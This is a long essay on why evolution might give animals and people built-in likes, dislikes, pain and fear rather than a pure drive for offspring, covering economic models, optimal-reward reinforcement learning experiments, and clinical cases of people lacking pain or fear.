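Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of ignorance with a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers. A river crossing is less dangerous than meeting a bear, but they say rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many crossings. They explain the mismatch by the information each decision requires. There is rarely a good reason to walk up to a large animal with fangs and claws, so an inherited fear is a safe guide. There are many good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is wise depends on the current, the depth and what is on the other side, so the hiker's own judgment is more reliable than any inherited rule.

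They present this as an anecdote, without accident figures. Unlike rivers, bears also charge, so the need to react quickly could explain some of the difference. Researchers could test the model's prediction that inherited fears should be strongest where local information rarely changes the best action.

The model also suggests that animals should copy each other more when their lineage has information about a danger. Suppose a second rabbit arrives and sees how far the first one keeps from the fox. The first rabbit's distance reflects both the inherited signal and its own impression. With the original variances of 1 and 4, the second rabbit should therefore give that distance 83 per cent of the weight and its own impression the rest. If the first rabbit keeps 26 metres away and the second would keep 20 metres away based on its own impression alone, the second should keep 25 metres away. If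 the lineage had no information, the second rabbit should give the first one's distance only half the weight. Rayo and Robson suggest that this difference is why monkeys learn from each other to fear snakes but not flowers.

### Why a want and not a belief

The rabbit could also reach the right distance by inheriting a belief. If it wanted only offspring but was born believing that the best distance was about 30 metres, with a variance of 1, it would combine this with its own impression and keep 26 metres away. Rayo and Robson's explanation therefore depends on their assumption that animals can't inherit such beliefs, or at least not easily.

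Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) offer some reasons for this assumption in *Information, evolution and utility*. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour the degree of liking that leads to the most surviving offspring, however complicated carrots' effects on the body are. Knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health and births would be far harder to build in by trial and error, because many more things would have to be right at once. They compare grammar, which can be described fairly completely in a couple of dozen pages, with nutrition, which takes thousands.

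This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a simple liking against a detailed theory. An animal could inherit just the belief that carrots lead to healthy young. But even that requires some idea of young and of what leads to them, and genes may be no better able to target those ideas than the idea of death. A liking for a sweet taste requires neither idea, so the assumption is plausible, but it is about brains and genes, and neither model tests it.

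A clever enough animal could infer some of the inherited information from its own wants. Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to treat a strong feeling as evidence. Pregnant women often come to dislike certain foods, some of which contain toxins that can reach the fetus. A woman who trusted her distaste would have been right to do so even before anyone knew about the toxins.

But an animal that reasons like this can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the rabbit notices that it dislikes being closer than 30 metres and infers that its ancestors did best at that distance. It raises its estimate of the best distance from 10 metres to 26. It still has the dislike, which now pulls it from 26 metres to 29.2. To choose well, the rabbit would have to ignore the dislike after learning from it. Samuelson and Swinkels think it unlikely that our ancestors systematically drew such inferences from their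 feelings, and they leave these inferences out of their model.

### Animals that misread the evidence

Rayo and Robson's animal draws the right conclusions from the local information it has. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an animal that doesn't. In their model, an animal must accept or reject an option. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It gets an impression of each probability and has to convert both impressions into estimates by the same rule, even if one impression is far more reliable than the other. The animal assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and may also have a built-in liking *u* for accepting. It accepts if

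*u* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0.

One of their examples can describe an antelope that must either run from a lion or stay still. If it runs, its chance of escaping may be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and it judges this chance perfectly. If it stays still, its chance is always one in three, but its estimate is random and may also be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

When the two options look equally good to the antelope, running actually gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving on average, compared with 33 per cent for staying still. It is therefore too reluctant to run, and a built-in liking for running would help. The best value of *u* is 1/3, which raises the antelope's survival rate from 50 per cent with no built-in liking to about 52.5 per cent. An antelope that knew both chances exactly would survive 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking removes only some of its mistakes.

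Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *u* depends only on the animal's error when it is close to undecided, because a small push makes no difference to an animal that has already made up its mind. So an animal that overrates an option on average may still need a push towards it, if it underrates the option in the close cases. When an animal's impressions carry almost no information about the truth, the best push can be so strong that the animal can hardly resist it. Their example is blinking, which we can't put off for more than a few seconds. We are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

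Better information usually reduces the built-in push that an animal needs, but there are exceptions. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, two options each have a 25 per cent chance of success on average, as does rejecting them. The first option's chances are usually poor but sometimes excellent, while the second's are spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. The animal sees each option's chances accurately, which helps it more with the first option because those chances vary more. Yet selection should discourage the animal from taking the first option and neither encourage nor discourage it from taking the second. The animal accepts the first option without hesitation when it is excellent, so the cases that make the animal hesitate are usually poor, with an average chance of success of about 18 per cent. Ignorance therefore tends to go with built-in value, but the link depends on which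 decisions are close.

They also use their approach to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms, although both can kill and both can be good to eat. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and the traveller otherwise notices nothing. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but survivors will not eat it again, so the total risk stays at 0.2 per cent. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, and has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings.

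Selection should therefore produce the strongest fear of dangers that kill without warning. The numbers are invented, and real snakes are less extreme, since people often see them in time or survive a bite. But the argument still gives a reason for fear to persist when we hear that a particular swamp has no snakes, because such information will sometimes be wrong and we may not live to correct it.

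### Vromen's objections

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen criticises Robson's 2001 and 2002 papers on utility functions. Several of Vromen's objections also apply to the later models.

In one of these papers, Robson imagines an animal choosing repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. It tries each in turn, keeps a running total of how much better one has done than the other, and settles on the better one once the difference is large enough. Vromen objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced such a problem, and doubts that they could have kept the total. An animal that remembered only its latest result might switch between the gambles indefinitely, even with the right utility function. In Vromen's view, Robson assumes the animal is already intelligent and mainly shows the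 advantages of that intelligence. This is a fair criticism of Robson's claim to explain how preferences first arose, but it matters less for explaining why intelligent animals still have them.

Vromen also argues that Robson compares only two designs, the automaton and the flexible reasoner with fixed wants. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed that the mind instead contains many specialised mechanisms, each responding to its own kind of problem and guiding what the animal learns. Such mechanisms can produce new desires as well as new beliefs, and having many of them can make behaviour flexible. Rayo and Robson's four cases leave out this possibility too. The evidence on fear suggests that the proposal is at least partly right, since mice and monkeys seem to have inherited machinery for learning particular fears. But this machinery still carries information from the lineage and produces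 dislikes, so it mostly changes the details of Rayo and Robson's answer.

Vromen is also unconvinced by Robson's argument that inheriting a number for each food takes fewer resources than inheriting an instruction for every pair of foods. He sees no reason to assume that an animal without these numbers would need an instruction for every pair. A bird could inherit a single instruction to take the redder of two berries. Robson also counts the resources needed to store the numbers but not the effort of comparing them every time the animal chooses, so his calculation doesn't establish that using numbers takes fewer resources overall.

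### Does selection reach the best design?

All these models identify the best utility function and assume that selection produces something like it. Vromen grants this for the sake of argument, but there are reasons to doubt it. Mutations are random, and chance can outweigh small advantages. An animal's existing structures also limit what can evolve next, as Vromen notes in discussing the biologist Stephen Jay Gould.

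Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likes and dislikes are fairly easy for selection to adjust. In their model, fitness rises steadily as a built-in liking approaches its best value, so a series of small mutations can reach it without any one of them having to produce a complete new mechanism.

In the example of the rabbit and the fox, selection can stop well short of the best weight for the built-in term and still achieve most of the possible improvement. The best weight is 4, which reduces the average squared error to 0.8, compared with 4 at a weight of 0. A weight of 1 reduces the error to 1.25, which is 86 per cent of the possible improvement, and weights of 3 and 8 both achieve about 99 per cent. Selection would therefore act strongly on a rabbit with no built-in dislike and very weakly on one whose dislike was roughly right. We should expect real animals to have dislikes of about the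 right strength, but not exactly. That is enough for the argument against wanting only offspring, because in this example any positive weight is better than none.

Some evidence suggests that animals can come close to the best behaviour. Robson describes an experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor in which great tits chose between two sources of food without knowing how often each would provide it. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible return. The result shows that they were good at getting food, but it doesn't show that they valued food as strongly as they should.

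A more serious problem arises when the lasting facts change. Suppose new foxes arrive that are so slow that 10 metres really is the best distance. The rabbits that trust their inherited signal will still keep 26 metres away, with a squared error of 256, whereas rabbits that wanted only offspring would have an average squared error of 4. Selection would gradually correct the inherited distance, as it may have done with the quolls that lost their fear of dingoes. Until then, the inherited signal would leave the rabbits worse off.

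Rayo and Robson accept that this may have happened to humans. They argue that built-in wants served hunter-gatherers well but may no longer maximise fitness, partly because of contraception. In the 2014 revision they apply the model to the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer. People can now satisfy their inherited liking for food, comfort and sex without having many children, and these wants persist even though their link to offspring has weakened.

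## Limited planning and the rewards that compensate for it

A rabbit could know as much as all its ancestors combined and still choose badly. It might know that hawks kill, that dead rabbits can't reproduce and that its burrow is safe, yet fail to work out in time that it should stop eating clover and run. It has to use these facts to predict the results of each possible action, and the computation this takes grows very quickly the further ahead the rabbit looks.

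### The cost of looking ahead

Suppose that at each step the rabbit can go forward, left or right, or stay where it is. Over three steps, it has 4³ = 64 possible sequences. Over eight steps, it has 4⁸ = 65,536. If it could check 1,000 sequences a second, it would need 0.06 seconds to check all the three-step sequences and more than a minute to check all the eight-step ones. A rabbit's pregnancy lasts about a month. If the rabbit made one choice a minute for that long, the number of possible sequences would have about 26,000 digits.

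Chance makes this worse. If each action can turn out in two ways, eight steps have nearly 17 million possible futures.

A clever planner doesn't need to check every sequence separately. Going left and then right may lead to the same place as going right and then left, so the planner can work out the value of that place once and reuse it. This makes it easy to plan eight steps ahead in a very small world. But the number of situations also grows quickly as more things matter. If only thirty things matter to the rabbit, and each can be in one of two states, there are more than a billion situations.

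Real planners therefore have to stop somewhere. A simple planner that looks *n* steps ahead scores an action *a* in a situation *s* as

*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′) [*R* + γ max *Q*ₙ₋₁(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *P*(*s*′) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′, *R* is the reward for that step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The sum covers every situation the action might lead to, and "max" picks the best next action *a*′. The calculation ends with *Q*₀ = 0, so it ignores any rewards after the last step.

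Now suppose a hawk will catch the rabbit unless its first step is to the left, into its burrow, and the rabbit can't have a litter before the eighth step. If the rabbit looks three steps ahead and cares only about litters, all 64 sequences score zero, including the 48 in which the hawk catches it. It has to pick at random, so it goes left one time in four. If it looked eight steps ahead, it would see that it can have a litter only if it enters the burrow first.

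A built-in penalty for being caught would also save the rabbit. With a penalty of 1, the 48 fatal sequences score −1 and the other 16 score 0, so the rabbit goes left after checking only 64 sequences.

Planning further ahead doesn't help if the rewards are still beyond the agent's horizon. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on AI agents built on language models, proves this for every horizon shorter than the task. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between a good path and a decoy, and it takes the decoy when the two look equal. Neither path gives a reward within the steps the agent can foresee, but the good path gives one on the next step. In a task of 100 steps, a perfect planner would collect 24 rewards, and an agent that looked three steps ahead would collect none. If that agent settled ties at random, it would collect about half the rewards.

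### The optimal reward problem

The penalty for being caught was easy to guess because the example contained only one danger, but in general it isn't obvious which rewards would help a limited agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated finding such rewards as a search problem, which researchers now call the *optimal reward problem*.

The search starts with an agent that learns or plans in a particular way, a range of environments, a measure of success *F* and a list of candidate reward functions. For each candidate *r*, the agent lives through many simulated lifetimes, trying to get as much of *r* as it can. *F* then gives a score to each lifetime's history *h*. The solution is the candidate with the highest average score:

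best reward = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)].

In evolution, *F* is fitness and *r* is what the animal likes and dislikes. If the rewards being compared include one that rewards fitness directly, the best reward can't do worse than that one, by definition. So the experiments are interesting only for how much better the best reward does and what it encourages.

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and each meal added one to the agent's fitness. The agent learned by trial and error, without planning.

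In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.5 when it had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was. It usually gave a hungry agent −0.05 a step, but only −0.01 while a box was opening. Opening an empty box therefore reduced the penalty, so the agent kept practising. By the time food appeared, it had already learned to run between the boxes and eat from both. An agent given the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box.

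This reward made up for a short life, which left little time to learn, rather than for a short planning horizon. It also had to be well balanced. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they ate less because they spent too much time opening them.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 points each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn, partly because the agent had to carry the worm to the pond without eating it. If the agent lived for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had time to learn to fish but not to benefit enough to make learning worthwhile. The best reward function for these lifespans made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, even though fish were worth more. For lifespans of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward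 function made fish attractive and worms unpleasant. An animal's strongest built-in aversion might therefore be to something harmless, or even good for it, that would distract it from something it can do better.

### Planning depth and the hungry bird

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested limited planning directly with a simulated bird. The bird lived on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could move in four directions or eat, and it always saw where the worm was. Its success was measured by the number of worms it ate.

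The bird learned what its actions did and planned with the formula above. From the worst starting point, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it couldn't plan that far ahead, all its actions looked equally good, and it wandered at random even though it could see the worm.

The researchers then let the search add a reward for doing things the bird had not done recently. If the bird had last taken an action in its current situation *c* steps ago, taking it again earned a multiple of 1 − 1/*c*, which is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. This reward tends to send the bird down each corridor in turn.

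They found the best mix of the two rewards for every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird didn't plan, so it acted at random whatever its rewards. From depth 8, it could always plan its way to the worm, and the added reward gave no benefit. At the depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the added reward did at least as well as a bird that cared only about worms but looked two steps further ahead. With five actions to choose from at each step, looking two steps further means considering 25 times as many action sequences.

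### When the problem is perception

Better planning doesn't help if the planner misunderstands its world. In another experiment, both teams used the same corridors but hid the worm until the bird stood on the worm's square. The bird could now plan to any depth, but it assumed that what it could currently see was all it needed to know, so it didn't keep track of which corridors it had searched.

| Bird | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) | Worms per step over 200,000 steps (Sorg and colleagues) |
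|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 1.09 | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Also rewarded for actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded: tracks where the worm could be | not tested | 0.1153 |

The bird that wanted only worms typically found about one and then got stuck. After finding food at the end of a corridor, it kept expecting food there and checking the same place. It did far worse than a bird that moved at random, because its careful planning relied on a false belief about where food would be.

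The best reward function weighted the reward for neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. The bird's expectations were as wrong as before, but it now had a strong enough reason to leave. It scored about 65 per cent as much as the unbounded bird.

In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues found that an aversion could help. One grid had a dark room covering two squares, which the bird could not tell apart. Worms appeared in the two right-hand corners. A bird rewarded only for worms kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because it predicted that it would come out on the other. It averaged 0.0138 worms a step.

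The search could now also reward or punish the bird for being in places where its predictions tended to fail. It selected a heavy penalty for being there, with a weight of −0.963, and a small reward for actions the bird had rarely tried. The bird took the long way round and averaged 0.0895 worms a step, nearly matching the 0.0903 averaged by the best bird that avoids the room.

The same penalty worked in a grid where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The reward designed for the dark room raised the average from 0.0335 to 0.0782, close to the 0.0806 reached with the best reward for the fan grid. So a single aversion to unpredictable places worked in two different environments, as an inherited aversion would have to.

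Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety. The room itself didn't harm the bird, and a better reasoner would probably have walked straight through it. The penalty helped only because this bird couldn't cope with the room. People's fear of the dark may work partly this way, although darkness also hid real predators from our ancestors.

### Would a perfect reasoner need any added reward?

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's objective. They argued that added rewards therefore have less opportunity to help as agents improve.

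The first part follows almost directly from the definitions, and Sorg's later thesis treats it that way. An unbounded agent here means the best possible rule for turning past experience into action. If that rule already achieves as much of the objective as possible, changing the reward can't improve on it. This fits Rayo and Robson's view that a fully informed animal would do best to want only offspring, but the result requires more than deep planning. The bird that couldn't see the worm could plan to unlimited depth and still needed an added reward.

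The second part is an empirical claim, supported mainly by a few small examples. In the corridors, the benefit grew from nothing at depth 0 to a peak at an intermediate depth, then disappeared at depth 8. A slightly better planner can therefore gain more from an added reward than a worse one. We should expect the benefit to vanish as an agent approaches perfection, but not to shrink with every improvement.

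Sorg and colleagues built most of these worlds to reveal a particular weakness, but they also included one standard test, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every setting of its learning system except the coarsest.

They also held the agents' other features fixed and compared only their rewards, because finding the best limited agent was too hard. A designer could have left the short-sighted bird's wants unchanged and given it a rule to search the corridors in order whenever it saw no way to reach a worm. That rule, which is closer to a reflex than to a value, might have worked just as well.

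### Storing an estimate instead of a want

A planner with a short horizon can also keep its original goal and estimate what will happen after its horizon. Suppose a healthy rabbit can expect to have four more young, a wounded rabbit one, and a dead rabbit none. The rabbit could look three steps ahead and credit each plan with 4, 1 or 0, depending on whether it ends up healthy, wounded or dead. It would avoid wounds and death only because they would reduce the number of young it could expect.

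Sorg shows that such estimates are equivalent to a certain kind of built-in reward. Let *L*(*s*) be the number of young the rabbit can expect in situation *s*. Instead of adding *L* at the end of a plan, reward the rabbit at each step for any rise in *L* and punish it for any fall. Over three steps, and ignoring discounting, the added rewards come to

[*L*(*s*₁) − *L*(*s*₀)] + [*L*(*s*₂) − *L*(*s*₁)] + [*L*(*s*₃) − *L*(*s*₂)] = *L*(*s*₃) − *L*(*s*₀).

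The middle terms cancel. Every plan starts from the same *s*₀, so subtracting *L*(*s*₀) doesn't change which plan is best. A rabbit that hates being wounded can therefore make the same choices as one that only knows how many fewer young it would have if it were wounded.

If a short horizon is the planner's only limit, accurate estimates correct for it completely, and no other reward can do better. A short horizon therefore explains why an animal should treat injury as bad without working out the consequences each time, but not why it should treat injury as bad in itself. The rabbit would still need a source for its estimates. It can't calculate them, and it can't learn from its own death how many fewer young it would leave, so its lack of knowledge matters as well as its limited planning.

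Built-in rewards can do better than estimates when the planner also makes mistakes about what will happen within its horizon. Suppose a ledge leads to good grass, and one crossing in ten ends in a fall. A rabbit that imagines only two crossings has an 81 per cent chance of imagining no fall. Knowing exactly how good the grass is won't help, because the mistake is about the crossing. A dislike of ledges would make the rabbit more careful even when it failed to imagine falling.

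Sorg tested this kind of mistake in mazes of 25 squares, eight of which were pits that sent the agent back to the start. One move in five went astray, and the agent imagined only two outcomes of each action. With rewards that could depend on every step of a plan, it performed close to the best possible and better than with estimates applied only at the end. Even with perfect estimates, it did better looking one step ahead than three, because the longer plans contained more errors. But each agent developed its rewards during its life in a single maze, whereas an inherited dislike has to work in many places.

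Sorg also tested larger planners in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Each program simulated 100 continuations before each move. When the programs looked two moves ahead, changing their rewards gave no advantage over adding an estimate of the position's value at the end of each continuation. At 16 moves, programs with changed rewards won more games. At 32 moves, the best reward function and the best estimate did about equally well, perhaps because 100 continuations were too few for either to correct the planner's errors.

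### Worlds where the agent can die

Most of these experiments involve food, and none of the birds could die. The reward that helped them find hidden worms favoured neglected actions. The same reward could be disastrous for a rabbit, because it would favour approaching foxes if the rabbit had been avoiding them. The penalty for unpredictable places is closer to fear, but it protected the bird from wasting time rather than from danger.

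Sorg's thesis includes one deadly world, based on the computer game *Hunt the Wumpus*. The player explores a cave of 16 squares, one of which hides a monster that eats anyone who enters. Other squares may contain deadly pits. The player can smell the monster from a neighbouring square and feel a draught next to a pit. The player has one arrow, and killing the monster earns 1 point. Most other steps lose 0.01 points, and dying ends the game.

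The program had the correct probability of pits and updated its beliefs correctly. To save computation, it planned as if it would never learn anything more about the cave, so it assigned no value to exploring. It averaged 0.266 points a game, and 0.508 when it was given a bonus for actions with uncertain results.

Adding a form of curiosity helped the program even in a deadly world. The program already avoided likely pits because dying would prevent it from killing the monster. But Sorg tested only bonuses for exploration, not penalties for signs of danger, so the experiment can't show whether fear would have helped too.

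*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses how an agent should act when it must survive to earn more reward. An ideal agent weighs quick gains against what it could earn later if it survived, much as a bird does when deciding whether to drive a crow from her nest. It does this without any separate penalty for death.

Whether such an agent acts cautiously depends on how far it looks ahead. Suppose a rabbit gets 1 unit of food per step beside the hedge, where it is safe, and 1.5 units per step in the open, where it has a 50 per cent chance of dying after it eats. If it looks one step ahead, it feeds in the open. If it looks two steps ahead, the best plan that starts at the hedge gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 units, and the best plan that starts in the open gives an average of 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. It therefore starts at the hedge, even with no built-in dislike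 of the open. The one-step rabbit would need such a dislike, worth more than half a unit, to make the same choice.

This example is consistent with Sorg and colleagues' conjecture, but it is too simple to be much evidence for it. The 2025 analysis doesn't test the conjecture either, because it doesn't cover whether a different reward would serve a limited agent better. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey faced death and evolved their own rewards, but the experiment didn't vary how far ahead the prey could plan. A proper test would place agents that plan different distances ahead among predators and use a search to find how much each agent should dislike the sight of a predator.

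## Humans, who know that they will die

Adult humans know what rabbits probably never learn, that a bad enough injury kills and that death is permanent and would end whatever they still hoped to do. If this knowledge were enough to protect them, people without an inherited aversion to some danger would be about as safe as everyone else. A few people lack such an aversion because of a rare mutation, a disease or brain damage, and doctors have recorded what happens to them.

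### People born without pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain, although their sense of touch usually works. *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Nikola Grahek, reports that these people have to learn which sensations signal harm and keep reminding themselves. Many still suffer serious cuts, bruises and burns early in life, then keep using the injured part, which keeps it from healing.

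In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and their colleagues described six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All six had bitten their own lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. These injuries are weak evidence about reasoning, because a two-year-old doesn't know what an injury can lead to.

Adults are a fairer test. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, reached her sixties before doctors recognised that she felt almost no pain, so the condition needn't be fatal. But she regularly burned and cut herself doing housework, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She also put off treatment for a damaged hip, and later for an arthritic hand, until it was almost too late. Her mutations may also make her less anxious, which could partly explain her injuries and delays.

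According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most people born without pain don't live past their twenties. It gives no figures, and any count based on patients diagnosed as children would miss people like Cameron. Some forms of the condition also prevent sweating, so some young children die of overheating, however careful they and their parents are.

Reasoning could not have prevented some of the harm. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an online essay that collects many such cases, quotes a description of Miss C., whose surgeon blamed her inability to feel pain for severe damage to her knees, hip and spine. She apparently didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep, which other people do before their joints become inflamed. She could have made a habit of checking her hands for burns, but she couldn't think about her posture while asleep.

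A reflex without any unpleasant feeling might have been enough to make her turn over. People born without pain lack both the warning and the unpleasantness, so we can't tell from their injuries which of the two they needed.

### Brand's warning devices

An attempt to help leprosy patients came closer to separating pain's warning from its unpleasantness. In *Pain*, Brand (1993) describes his career treating leprosy, first in India and later at a research centre in Carville, Louisiana. The disease destroys the nerve endings that detect harmful heat, pressure and chemicals. Brand concluded that most of the ulcers and missing fingers of leprosy come from injuries that patients don't feel. He once watched a man run on a dislocated ankle to get near the head of a line. The end of the leg bone broke through the skin, and Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee.

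Brand and his colleagues spent years trying to replace the missing pain signal. They built gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Unlike a toddler who has never felt pain, most leprosy patients felt it earlier in life and know what it is for. The devices gave them the same information pain would have, but the warnings didn't hurt.

According to the summary of Brand's book in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on.

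The shocks were unpleasant, but a patient could stop them by flicking a switch as easily as by putting down a hot pan. An unpleasant signal protects a hand only if protecting the hand is the easiest way to stop the signal. People can't switch off ordinary pain at will, but when they get the means, some use it much as Brand's patients did. A footballer, for example, may have a painkilling injection so that he can finish a match on an injured knee.

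The devices are a better test than inborn insensitivity to pain, but still a rough one. The evidence is Brand's observations of his patients, with no sample size or comparison group. Patients may have ignored the alarms because they distrusted the sensors, which would be sensible if false alarms were common. A labourer who needed his day's wages might also have chosen to keep working and accept a blister.

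A later trial of painless warnings had more hopeful results. Caroline Abbott, Neil Reeves and their colleagues (2019) studied people with diabetes who had lost feeling in their feet and had already had foot ulcers. Everyone wore insoles that measured pressure, but only one group received alerts to relieve it. Over up to 18 months, the group with alerts developed four ulcers and the other group ten. Only 58 people took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but some people evidently act on a painless warning. Engineers have also tried again with leprosy. UCT News' *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a glove with temperature and pressure sensors that was then on trial at a hospital in New Delhi.

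People wearing the insoles could usually relieve the pressure just by walking about or sitting down, while Brand's patients often had to abandon what they were doing. Perhaps information is enough when acting on it is easy, but people need something more forceful when acting on it conflicts with a goal they care about. This fits a view described in 1000-Word Philosophy (2025) that pain exists to prompt protective action, not to report damage.

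### Why a planner shouldn't control its own pain

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella has imagined a nervous system in which feelings always agree with the best available plan. A thirsty man with this nervous system would enjoy running across burning sand towards water. We might expect evolution to have favoured it, since the man would reach the water without fighting his own pain.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* objects that the plan might be wrong. The sand may be hotter than the man thinks, the distance greater, or the water gone. If his feelings depended on the plan, he would go on enjoying the run while his feet burned. Ordinary pain depends on the state of his feet, whatever he believes about the water. He can still run if he thinks it worthwhile, but every step hurts, and the pain may eventually force him to reconsider.

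This reason for pain to be terminal applies however fast an attack is and however far ahead the animal can plan. An instrumental aversion can fail when the beliefs behind it are wrong. If the man minded burns only because they might stop him from getting water, he would stop minding them as soon as he wrongly concluded that they wouldn't.

Some patients feel pain without minding it. Brand met a woman in India who had had a lobotomy for severe pain. She told him that the pain was still agonising, but that she no longer worried about it. Patients who receive morphine after pain has begun sometimes give similar reports. Pain's warning and its unpleasantness are therefore at least partly separate in the brain, and evolution could in principle have given us the warning alone. But surgery and morphine also change much else, so these patients can't show how well a healthy person would manage with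 pain they didn't mind.

### The woman who feared suffocation but not snakes

An American woman known to researchers as S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help produce fear, to a rare genetic disease. Justin Feinstein, Ralph Adolphs and their colleagues (2011) took her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house, and showed her frightening films. She had told them that she hated snakes and spiders, but in the shop she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones, explaining that she was curious. She reported very little fear throughout.

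S.M. has normal intelligence and knows in general terms what can kill her. She has brought up three sons, so a person can get by without much fear of external threats. But people have threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and the day after the knife attack she again walked past the park where it happened. Feinstein and his colleagues suggest that her difficulty recognising and avoiding threats has contributed to such encounters.

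The evidence comes from one woman, S.M., who lived in a poor, high-crime area where a fearful person might have faced threats too. Damage to the amygdala also affects how people judge faces, and S.M. tends to find untrustworthy-looking strangers approachable, so she may get into danger partly because she misreads people. In that case she lacks information as well as fear, and we can't tell how well sound judgment alone would have protected her.

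In 2013 the same group reported that S.M. panicked after a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, the gas that triggers the feeling of suffocation in humans and other mammals. Identical twins with similar brain damage also panicked, but only three of twelve people with undamaged brains had panic attacks. All three patients had volunteered and knew it was an experiment, but that didn't stop the panic.

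The experiment shows that a person can lose the fear of snakes and knives but keep the fear of suffocation. If human self-protection depended on one general fear of dying, located in the amygdala, both fears should have disappeared. The experiment included too few people to show that losing the amygdala makes panic more likely.

### One survival instinct or many defences?

*Terror management theory*, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, starts from a general instinct to survive. According to the theory, people have this instinct but know that they will die, and this would cause paralysing terror if culture didn't keep it under control. Culture does this by giving people beliefs that the world has meaning and that they play a valuable part in it. If the theory is right, people will defend these beliefs more strongly when reminded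 of death.

Buss, who objected that human fears are tied to particular dangers, also asked why knowledge of death should cause terror. That knowledge might just as well have led people to plan their lives carefully or to seek as much sexual pleasure as they could. The theory assumes that the thought of death is frightening, but an evolutionary explanation also has to explain why it is.

His other main objection is that soothing one's own fears helps only indirectly with survival and reproduction, whereas selection favours traits that solve problems such as finding food, avoiding predators or attracting a mate. If terror did stop our ancestors from acting, selection could have reduced it, but Buss doubts that this would have taken half a dozen elaborate mechanisms, including self-esteem, loyalty to one's group and managing one's reputation. He notes that self-esteem rises when people gain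 a promotion or a new partner and falls when they lose one, which suggests that it tracks social success, whether or not it also eases the fear of death.

Mark Landau, Solomon, Pyszczynski and Greenberg answered evolutionary criticisms of this kind in 2007. They accepted that many separate systems keep humans alive, and treated the "survival instinct" as shorthand for the tendency those systems share. They described the terror of death as a side effect of intelligence that people came to manage through culture. On this account, the terror need not have evolved for a purpose, and the beliefs that relieve it need not all have evolved to do so.

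This answer deals with much of Buss's criticism and makes the theory compatible with S.M.'s case, but it weakens the theory's starting point. A fear of heights, a fear of snakes and a horror of suffocation don't amount to a fear of death unless something connects them to the thought of dying. Learning could make the connection, but a child's dread might then depend a good deal on what she had seen and what adults had told her.

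The theory's best-known experimental effect is now in doubt. In a typical experiment, some students write about their own death and others about a neutral topic such as watching television. They all then read an essay praising their country and another criticising it. The theory predicts that students who wrote about death will more strongly prefer the author who praises their country. A 2010 analysis by Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a moderately large average effect. But if experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, an average of published ones will be too high.

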